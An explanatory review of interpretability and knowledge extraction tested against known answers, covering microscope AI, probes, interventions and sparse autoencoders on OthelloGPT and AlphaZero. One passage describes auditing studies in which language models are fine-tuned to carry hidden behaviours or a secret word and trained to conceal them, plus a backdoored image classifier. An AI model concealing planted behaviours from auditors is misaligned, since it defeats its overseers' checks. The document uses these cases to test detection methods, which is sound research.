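# Testing knowledge extraction on networks trained on games and physical systems with known laws

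## Checking what was extracted from a network: planted rules and known laws

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the example data, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Some networks can do things that people cannot, such as predicting the structure of a protein from its sequence. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) take such cases as a sign that the network represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Knowledge extraction is the attempt to recover something a trained network has learned about its domain, in a form people can use. It is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Most interpretability work aims to understand the network itself, while knowledge extraction uses the network to learn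 about its subject, such as proteins, chess or planets.

The most ambitious version of the idea is called microscope AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes it as part of Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The proposal is to train a network to predict a large body of data, study what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without deploying the network to act. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it, and the translations themselves would hardly matter. The proposal was attractive as a safer alternative to building agents that act in the world on their own. According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and placed most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere.

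In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano (2021) remarked that interpretability research lacked compelling domains in which networks understand important things in ways people cannot. Sharkey and colleagues are more hopeful in their review, and say that current methods already allow versions of microscope AI. Their examples include chess concepts taken from the game-playing program AlphaZero, facial features that sway judges' decisions (from a network trained on mugshots and rulings), and previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell makes. These are single findings from narrow datasets, far from an interface to everything a network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues add that few scientists can do this work because it takes skill in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied.

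A more basic difficulty is that no textbook can confirm a new discovery. Suppose someone studies a network trained on cell images and reports that it relies on a feature of the cell nucleus that no biologist had noticed. The report may look equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. Sharkey and colleagues warn that faithful explanations of a network are hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and they cite several "interpretability illusions", readings that seemed persuasive and later proved false. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing. Plausibility is an especially bad guide for knowledge extraction, because a real discovery may look odd and a familiar idea will look right whether or not the network contains it.

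It makes sense to test an extraction method first on a problem whose answer is independently known. That answer is the ground truth, and the method is scored on how well its result matches it. Mark Neubauer's course notes *Learning Physics from the Machines* (2026), written for physics students at Illinois, place this kind of test at the lowest of four levels. At this level, rediscovery, a model finds a concept people already have, which Neubauer calls "a calibration test for interpretability". The higher levels are compression (a simpler description of known data), extension (a relation outside the standard set of features) and discovery (a new law that survives independent tests). He describes discovery as rare.

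The notes give a small example from particle physics. When a heavy particle decays, physicists can compute its mass m from the energy E and momentum p of the products, using m² = E² − p² in suitable units. Neubauer simulates 5,000 collisions. Half are signal events, which contain a particle with a mass near that of the top quark, and half are background events, with masses spread evenly over a wide range. He ranks eight candidate quantities by how well each separates the two groups on held-out collisions. The measure is the chance that a random signal event scores above a random background event, so random guessing would give 0.5. Mass and its square, which carries the same information, both reach 0.912, and no other candidate exceeds 0.540.

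This success was easy to achieve because Neubauer built the mass peak into the data and included mass in the list of candidates. The "machine" is a set of histograms, so there is no network to look inside. The exercise tests whether a ranking procedure can pick the right answer from a short list. Extracting a concept from a network that was not given the list is much harder, and a calibration's value depends heavily on how much of the answer the researcher supplied.

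A second reservation is that success on these tests may not transfer to unknown knowledge. Hubinger reports Olah's guess that networks develop clearer and more recognisable concepts as they improve, up to about human level, after which the concepts stay crisp but become alien. If he is right, known physics and familiar games are the easiest cases for extraction methods. Passing such tests would then be weak evidence that a method can extract unknown knowledge, but failing would still matter a lot, because if a method cannot find Newton's law in a network that has learned it, there is little reason to trust its results about anything new.

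### Two sources of ground truth

Experimenters can test an extraction method against a known answer by using a planted rule, which is a behaviour, fact or rule that they deliberately train into a network so that others can try to find it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned an existing language model, which means training it further on a new and usually smaller dataset. The new data included 300 conversations in which the model hints at a secret word, such as "gold", but the word itself appears nowhere in the training data. A second model, the auditor, gets the evidence an extraction method has produced and makes one guess at the word, which is either right or wrong.

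Experimenters usually add concealment training, which makes the network less likely to reveal its rule. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models around 14 hidden behaviours, such as getting more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Hubinger's post, which predates these models, describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher tampers with an image classifier, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools.

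The other way is to choose a subject where the answer is already known. A known-law domain is a game or physical system, such as Othello, whose rules or equations people have written down independently of any network trained on it. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves with a legal move. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The training data included no boards or rules. But a short program can work out the board from the moves, so the researchers knew the correct state of every square at any point in any game and could check whether the network represented the same board. If it did, the representation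 came from ordinary training and was not planted, as would be the case for a user of microscope AI.

### The tools

Most methods start from activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The Othello network has 512 of them at each of its eight layers for every move.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In Othello, a probe takes the 512 numbers at some layer after a given move and predicts whether a particular square is empty, black or white. If it does well on games it was not trained on, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. This is why Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses. Because the moves in Othello determine the board, a powerful enough probe could also compute the board from activations that only preserved the list of moves.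 Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with probes on an untrained network.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the extracted information. The experimenter changes activations and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. Li and colleagues altered activations until the probe classified one disc as black instead of white, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were the legal ones for the altered board.

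A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations that stands for a concept. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes such a direction for each square of an Othello board. It separates "my" discs from "yours", and black and white swap these labels at every move.

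Probes and concept vectors require someone to define a concept and label examples of it before the search begins, which is a serious limitation for microscope AI. A sparse autoencoder needs no such definitions or labels. It is a network trained to approximate an activation vector x by a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where the d's are learned directions, called features. Nearly all the a's are zero for any one input, so only a few of the many features are active. Trained on a chess network, it might produce a feature that is active only when a king is exposed, even if nobody had defined that concept beforehand. A person or a language model still has to look at the positions that activate the feature and decide what it means, and that decision again depends on what seems plausible.

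Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Given the times and heights of a ball dropped from 100 metres, it should return something close to h = 100 − 5t². The numbers can come from any source, including a network.

### State, law and mechanism

"The known answer" can mean the state, the law or the mechanism. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the discs on the board and whose turn it is, or a ball's height and velocity. The law is the rule that turns one state into the next or determines what is allowed in a state. The mechanism is the computation a particular network carries out, which may or may not follow the law. A domain with known laws provides ground truth about the state and the law, but not about the mechanism.

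The common term "world model" tends to blur the difference between a system's state and its law. In the weaker sense, a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state. Li and colleagues use a stronger definition, an understandable model of the process that produces the data, which includes the law. Evidence that one can reconstruct the state from a network does not settle whether the network has a world model in this stronger sense.

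The falling ball shows how far apart these can be. Round gravity to 10 metres per second squared and ignore the air. A ball dropped from 100 metres is at 100, 95 and 80 metres after 0, 1 and 2 seconds. Where is it after 3? One network might use the equation of motion. At 2 seconds the ball is falling at 20 metres per second, so in the next second it falls 20 + ½ × 10 = 25 metres, to 55. Another might fit a parabola through the last three heights and continue it, which comes down to a single line of arithmetic:

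next height = 3 × 80 − 3 × 95 + 100 = 55

The second recipe has no gravity in it and no velocity. It works for any evenly spaced numbers that lie on a parabola.

Symbolic regression on the predictions returns the same correct law for both networks. A linear probe does not separate them either, because it recovers the ball's velocity perfectly from both. The velocity at 2 seconds is (3 × 80 − 4 × 95 + 100) / 2 = −20, a weighted sum of the three heights, so the probe can read it from a network that holds the heights but never uses velocity.

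Intervention is a better test, but only if the experimenter predicts how much the output should change. Pushing the curve-fitting network's activations along the probe's velocity direction will change the stored heights and therefore the output, but not by the amount the equation of motion requires.

An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs from outside the range of the training data, also separates the two networks. If the ball is dropped on the Moon, the network with Earth's gravity built in makes wrong predictions, while the curve-fitter's predictions remain correct. Someone who took success on new cases as evidence of having learned the physics would therefore wrongly choose the curve-fitter.

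A trained network can follow a known law by a method that surprises researchers. The law of modular addition is trivial: add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a third, as on a clock face. Sharkey and colleagues recall that a small network trained on it learned a method built from Fourier transforms, which use waves, and that researchers understood this method only in retrospect. From the law, the researchers knew what the network's answers should be but very little about how it reached them. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs can compute in very different ways, one robustly and the other by brittle shortcuts.

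Researchers can know every step of a network's computation if they compile a simple program directly into its weights. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such networks as benchmarks, but a method that works on them may not work on a network that learned its solution through training. For trained networks, the nearest substitute for this ground truth is to replace a part with a hand-written version and measure how much performance drops. Christiano discusses an experiment of this kind on an image classifier, in which switching off the neurons that seemed to detect curves lowered accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written curve detector recovered about half of that loss. He thought this was the right sort of test but considered the result preliminary, because the sample was small and a full understanding should recover the whole loss.

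When the network's mechanism is unknown, a score against a known law is hard to interpret. If a method fails to find the law, the method may be poor, or the network may never have learned the law. Planted rules are easier here because experimenters can check separately that the network learned the rule. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, asked their model to hint at any word and confirmed that it hinted at the secret one. If the method does find the law, the network may still be computing something else, like the curve-fitter. Neubauer asks students to distinguish "the model uses this" from "this is physics", and to move from the first claim to the second only after tests on independent data. In a domain with known laws, the second claim is already settled, so a mistake about the first doesn't lead to a false belief about physics. With unknown knowledge, both claims are open. A user of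 microscope AI would want to believe an extracted formula because the network predicts well, but if the network makes its predictions some other way, their accuracy supports the formula only for inputs where someone has checked that the formula and the network agree.

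## Othello: the board inside a network trained on moves

An Othello game starts with four discs on the central squares, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps opposing discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A player who cannot trap any disc misses a turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins. One part of the game's law determines which moves a position allows, and the other determines how a move changes the board.

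Li and colleagues trained one network on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves and a second on move lists from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On games outside the training data, the first network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the first network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it on data without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%. Most later work studies the network trained on random games, known as OthelloGPT.

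### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only a little better than the 26% to 29% they got on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, a small network with one hidden layer, got down to 1.7% at the trained network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

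Probes can recover part of the board from the untrained network because even random layers preserve some trace of earlier moves, and a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Colour is harder to recover because it can change many times in a game. The more powerful probe could not recover the colours from the untrained network's activations, so the trained network must have done most of that computation itself.

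To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues intervened on one disc at a time, changing the activations x in small steps:

new x = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the step size. One edit in a middle layer is not enough, because later layers partly undo the change by drawing on activations from earlier moves, which still encode the old board. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

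They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves on this list plus the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it takes the place of a legal move, so 0.12 means one wrong move in about 17 positions.

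A second set of 1,000 altered boards contained only positions that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these, against 2.59 without the edit. It cannot have learned the right moves for these boards from its training games, so it must derive them from the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network represents the state and uses it. It is also some evidence about the first part of the law, because the network's way of getting from a board to its legal moves works even on boards that legal play can't produce. However, each edit changes only one disc, and the test doesn't cover the second part of the law, how the board is updated.

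### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this conclusion depended on how the squares were labelled. Linear probes reached about 75% accuracy when the labels were black, white and empty. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

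A short game shows why. The four possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, which means that the black discs start on D4 and E5 and the white ones on D5 and E4. Black plays C5 and traps the disc on D5. White plays C4 and traps the one on D4. Black answers with B3, which traps the disc on C4 and leaves D4 alone. The square D4 goes through all four combinations of colour and turn:

| Moves so far | To move | Disc on D4 | For the player to move |
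|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | black | mine |
| C5 | White | black | yours |
| C5, C4 | Black | white | yours |
| C5, C4, B3 | White | white | mine |

Suppose the activations contain one number that is +1 when D4 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", and another that is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Their product is +1 when D4 is black and −1 when it is white. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers, with some weights a and b. This sum is a + b or −a − b when D4 is black, and −a + b or a − b when it is white. Each pair adds up to zero, so no choice of weights puts both black cases above both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the product, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

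A linear probe can still separate empty squares from occupied ones. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that gets those right and guesses the colour of the rest should score about 75%, as observed.

The network's coding of discs as "mine" and "yours" suits its task because the same rule of legality covers both players. A move is legal if a line of your discs runs from the empty square to one of mine. If the discs were coded as black and white, the rule would need two versions and a check of whose turn it is.

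Both codings describe the same state, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. Yet switching codings raised the probe's score from 75% to nearly 100%. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong coding, even when the state is known. Someone eventually thought of a better coding for Othello, but in a domain where nobody knows what the network has learned, a researcher could easily conclude from a score of 75% that the network has no simple representation of the state.

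The new coding also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer and got 0.10 errors per position, about the same as with the earlier method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method and 2.73 without an edit.

### Seven language models

The results above all come from one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on two collections of games, one random and one from championships. When trained on all the random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 of these games, models trained from scratch had error rates between 36% and 74%. Pretraining on ordinary text often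 raised the error rate. On championship games, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 5.6% without pretraining and 13.6% with it.

The models did less well when they had to produce two moves at a time. After training from scratch on all the random games, they had error rates of 2.8% to 5.5% on this test, and 22% to 28% on championship games. Yuan and Søgaard connect the weaker performance with strategy and planning, but the random games contain no strategy, so the errors there must come from failing to track which moves are legal.

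To look for the board, Yuan and Søgaard compared two models instead of using probes, which they consider prone to picking up accidental correlations. They took both models' last-layer activations on the same games and looked for a linear map that turns one set into the other. In one version they specified which activations belonged together, and in the other the procedure had to find the matches. They report up to 99% accuracy for the second version and call their results considerably stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier studies provided.

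This claim is doubtful. A network prepares its prediction in its last layer, so two networks that both predict the legal moves will have similar last layers whether or not either of them computed the board along the way. Similarity between models also doesn't show whether a network uses a representation of the board to make its predictions, which is what the edits test. The study does establish that several kinds of model learn to play legally from moves alone, given enough games.

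### Looking for the board without labels

All the probes so far were trained to predict the correct board. A sparse autoencoder is trained without board labels, so Othello can test whether it finds the board anyway. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on the activations of OthelloGPT and as many on those of a similar network trained on chess games. They listed 128 properties for Othello, one for each colour on each of the 64 squares, and defined two scores.

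The first score, coverage, measures how well single features match single properties. It uses F1, a standard way to combine precision (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property holds). Suppose 30 positions have a black disc on D4, and a feature is active in 9 of them and in 1 other position. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45. Coverage takes the highest F1 of any feature for each property and averages these values over the list of properties.

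The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the board. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to find the features that indicate some property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they mark a disc on the reconstructed board whenever any feature that reliably indicates it is active, then compare the result with the real board. A feature that responds only to one common arrangement of discs gets a low coverage score because it misses most positions, but it can still contribute to a good reconstruction.

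Before this, researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by indirect signs, such as how few features are active at once and how closely their sum matches the original activations. With a known board, they can compare training methods by what the autoencoder finds. Karvonen and colleagues found features for individual pieces and, in chess, for pins and threats. Many other features only reflected superficial properties of the input, such as a particular move in the list. An early attempt seems to have found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT, judging by the title of a 2024 report that Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite in *From States to Dynamics*.

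Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions. Although the autoencoder is trained without labels, researchers must choose labels to test it. The "mine" and "yours" episode shows how serious this could be. A feature that is active exactly when D4 is "mine" would be a perfect discovery, but it would get a mediocre score against labels for black and white discs, because it is active for black on one turn and for white on the next.

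### One rule or many

OthelloGPT has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves, largely in parallel. It cannot update the board move by move, as a person following the game does, because a game can have 60 moves and, as Nanda and colleagues point out, the network's eight layers don't provide enough successive steps.

Some pieces of this computation are known. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer marks which squares are occupied by passing on the list of moves played. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move has just turned over. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the network predicted moves as if the disc had not changed colour, with 0.49 errors per position compared with 1.69 without the edit. The network therefore represents the change as well as the resulting board, which is relevant to the second part of the law.

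A 2024 analysis of individual neurons concluded that OthelloGPT probably works with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that each concern a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) quotes the example of a neuron that follows this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. The rule is right if B4 and C4 held the opponent's discs and D4 the player's own. But it only checks that B4 and C4 are occupied. If B4 already belonged to the player and C4 to the opponent, the new disc traps nothing in that direction and C4 keeps its colour, so other neurons have to correct the mistake.

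Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is E2 mine?", to predict the neuron's activation from the position. They limited each tree to four questions in a row. In the layer with the clearest rules, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced these neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its performance.

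Singh and colleagues also tested single rules. The tool might identify the neurons that respond when H3 is legal because of a certain diagonal. Switching these off should lower the probability of H3 more in positions where that diagonal makes it legal than in positions where another line does. Averaged over all 60 squares, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 in the first kind of position and by 0.031 in the second. Outside the central area, it fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first kind and 0.76% of the second. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the move kept a good part of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that they are missing other mechanisms. The search was not given the rules, but it was helped by questions that already used the terms Nanda and colleagues had found to fit the network: "mine", "yours" and discs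 just turned over.

A network with a bag of heuristics may still have learned the first part of the law, the rule for legal moves. Written out square by square, this rule is a long list of local patterns, such as an empty square followed in one direction by two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns between them. A network with a detector for each pattern would follow the rule perfectly in every position, and a machine that checks all squares at once might well be built this way. Such a network would lack only the general statement that the same rule holds everywhere on the board. People would have to supply that statement themselves after reading the list, which is a real obstacle to extracting a law that is not already known.

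The network's mistakes do count against the idea that it has learned a complete set of rules. Cao and colleagues added up all the probability that OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than looking at its top choice. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts late in the game. From about move 30, the network increasingly often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. With few empty squares left, most of which are likely to be legal, it may be able to predict legal moves without the whole board. Edits to the board still work in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

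Cao and colleagues also looked for the law in the activations. They distinguish three kinds of illegal move: on an occupied square, on an empty square where the disc traps nothing, and out of turn. Linear probes trained on labelled examples separated these from legal moves and from one another. This is a modest result, since a network trained to predict legal moves has to separate them from illegal ones. A detector that used no labels did much worse. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, compared with the normal shift at that stage of a game. A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying the same measure to the features of the best of eight kinds of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. The scores of legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, and Cao and colleagues did not test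 by intervention whether the shift affects the network's predictions.

### Do equal boards get equal answers?

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. For example, the sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both leave Black with discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, and White with discs on C6 and E4. A network that bases its predictions on the board should make the same predictions after both sequences. According to Cao and colleagues, an earlier study by Keyon Vafa and others found that the network trained on championship games sometimes predicts a move after one sequence and rejects it after another that leads to the same board.

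Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test of inductive bias, the kinds of function a learner tends to settle on when the data leave several open. They assign 0 or 1 at random to every board, fine-tune the network on 100 examples and record its answers on other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different random assignments. There is no right answer for a board that the network has not met in fine-tuning, so the test looks only at which sequences get the same answer:

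R-IB = probability of equal answers, given that two sequences lead to the same board

D-IB = 1 − probability of equal answers, given that they lead to different boards

R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state. A network needs to do well on both. One that always answers 1 respects the state perfectly and distinguishes nothing, and one that answers at random has the opposite problem. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. (An appendix describes the scale the other way round, but there too higher scores mean a stronger bias towards the state.)

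In ordinary games, two sequences that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass the test by recognising reordered lists without computing any board. Vafa and colleagues therefore built their test from 210 ten-move openings that all consist of the same moves in different orders and end on the same board, but pass through different boards along the way.

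They fine-tuned five kinds of network that had already been trained on Othello moves, and compared them with copies fine-tuned from random weights. One is a transformer, the same general type of network as OthelloGPT but larger. The other four, an RNN, an LSTM and two Mamba models, carry a running memory from one move to the next.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves |
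|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on the moves of 20 million games barely changed the transformer's R-IB but lowered its D-IB considerably. The trained transformer was about as consistent across equal boards as before, but more likely to give different boards the same answer. In the other four networks, training raised R-IB, sometimes by a lot, and lowered D-IB.

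Vafa and colleagues attribute the confusion of different boards to the networks grouping together boards that allow the same next moves. This can happen from the first move. White can reply with C4, C6 or E6 whether Black opens with C5 or D6, although the two openings produce different boards. A network that only has to predict legal moves gains nothing by distinguishing these boards at this point. The difference will matter later, but the network can still use the list of moves then.

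To test this, they split D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for different boards with different legal moves. All five networks scored higher in the second case. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board. The predicted board was often wrong in places, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the real board.

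The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they concern different uses of the board state. Probes and edits establish that OthelloGPT computes the board and uses it for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues ask what the network relies on when it has to learn something new from few examples, and there it seems to rely partly on the set of legal moves instead of the board. Neither R-IB nor D-IB tests whether the network has learned the law, because the random labels are unrelated to the rules of Othello. Changing the rules, as the MetaOthello project does, is a better test.

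There are also reasons not to put too much weight on the two scores. They depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the trained transformer's R-IB is 0.862 and its D-IB is 0.363, and with 500 they are 0.578 and 0.853. Fine-tuning may also damage what it is supposed to measure, an objection that matters more for planetary orbits. Learning a random label for every board is also a strange task. A network that represents the board square by square will naturally give similar answers to similar boards, which lowers its D-IB.

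Vafa and colleagues got a different result with more natural functions of the board. They fine-tuned the networks on three questions: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and a similar question about the edges. Earlier training on moves helped every network with all three. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. One would expect this if the earlier training had given it a usable representation of the board.

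They argue that networks with better inductive-bias scores do better on these tasks, and cite correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). But they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores for all ten networks gives almost the same sizes but negative signs, so the networks with higher ratios did worse. The untrained RNN is an extreme case that contributes a lot to this result, but the transformer shows the same pattern. Training on moves lowered its ratio from 4.5 to 1.9 and raised its accuracy on all three tasks. For the transformer, at least, a poor score on random labels did not mean that it was useless for real questions about the board.

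## AlphaZero: human chess concepts and new ones taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given the rules of chess and had to learn to play well, whereas OthelloGPT had to work out the rules of its game from lists of moves. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without seeing human games, so its network may contain knowledge of chess that people lack. This makes it a more attractive subject for microscope AI than OthelloGPT. But what is extracted from it is harder to check, because there is no complete written account of how to play chess well, as there is of which moves are legal.

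AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for every possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined, runs the network on that position, and uses the new value to update its estimate of every move on the line. A move is promising if it has led to good values so far, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has seldom tried it. After 800 rounds, AlphaZero picks a move that the search visited often.

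Training starts from a network with random weights. The program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move and who won the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, which in turn improves the next search. The rules come from the game program, which supplies the legal moves and detects the end of a game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained a network this way for a million steps and saved copies during training to study how its knowledge of chess developed.

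### How firm the answers are in chess

The rules of chess fully determine the answers to some questions about a position, such as whether a king is in check, whether a player can capture the queen, or whether the opponent threatens mate on the next move. A short program can compute these answers without error, just as one can compute the board in Othello.

Exact results also exist for endgames with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate through all of these positions and stored whether each is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. These tables could be used to check a network's value output in such endgames, but most positions in a game have more than seven pieces. The tables also contain no concepts, so they show which moves win but don't explain why.

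For most other positions, the best available answer is an engine's evaluation. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, adds up hand-written terms for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and so on. The sum is a good guide to who stands better, but it is an estimate, and another engine or another version of Stockfish will give a different number.

The individual terms are even weaker as ground truth. Players use "king safety" and "space" by convention, and a programmer turned each into a formula by deciding what to count and how much weight to give it. Players may accept that the formula roughly matches what they mean, but no fact about chess makes it the right one. McGrath and colleagues call their own choice of Stockfish arbitrary. If a network's version of king safety differs from the formula, the network's version may be better.

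### What, when and where

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They took the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and added 116 functions of their own, for things like forks, pins and pawn structure. They computed these numbers for positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes to predict them, one for each combination of concept, layer and saved copy of the network.

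Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, so a probe that could use all of them freely might fit its training positions by accident. The probes therefore minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

A larger λ pushes more weights to zero, which forces the probe to predict the concept from a small share of the activations. On positions outside the training set, the probe gets the score

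r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

Unlike OthelloGPT, AlphaZero receives the position itself as input. The input therefore already contains everything that can be calculated from the position, and a layer can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image and an encrypted copy of it, which contain the same information, though only the original is useful to a viewer.

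Their main control is therefore a probe on the raw input, which measures how much of a concept was readable before the network processed it. In another control, they replace the concept with random numbers, where a good score would mean that the probes can fit anything. They also probe copies of the network saved early in training, because even an untrained network spreads the input over many more activations.

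For each concept, the scores form a map with layers on one axis and training steps on the other. Stockfish's total evaluation can hardly be read from the network early in training. Its score starts to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levels off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² is above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts begin to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network is also learning the standard opening moves. A second training run produced very similar maps.

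Check, queen captures and threats become easier to read over the first several layers. This fits the network's design, in which each step combines only neighbouring squares, so connecting a bishop with a queen at the far end of a diagonal takes several layers. The score for mate threats by the opponent keeps rising throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. Other researchers have since pursued this question with interventions on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero.

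Other concepts, such as threats and material imbalance, are most readable at an early layer of the trained network and much less so in later layers. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Anyone who examined only the last layer, as Yuan and Søgaard did with their Othello models, would miss this information.

The probes did worst on concepts that involve pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Some of these scored close to zero in every layer. The network may still represent these concepts in a way the probes can't detect. Suppose that when a queen can be captured, the network marks her square with an activation. A probe that may use only a few activations will choose the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest, even though the network marks them all correctly.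 This problem probably affects pawn concepts most, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

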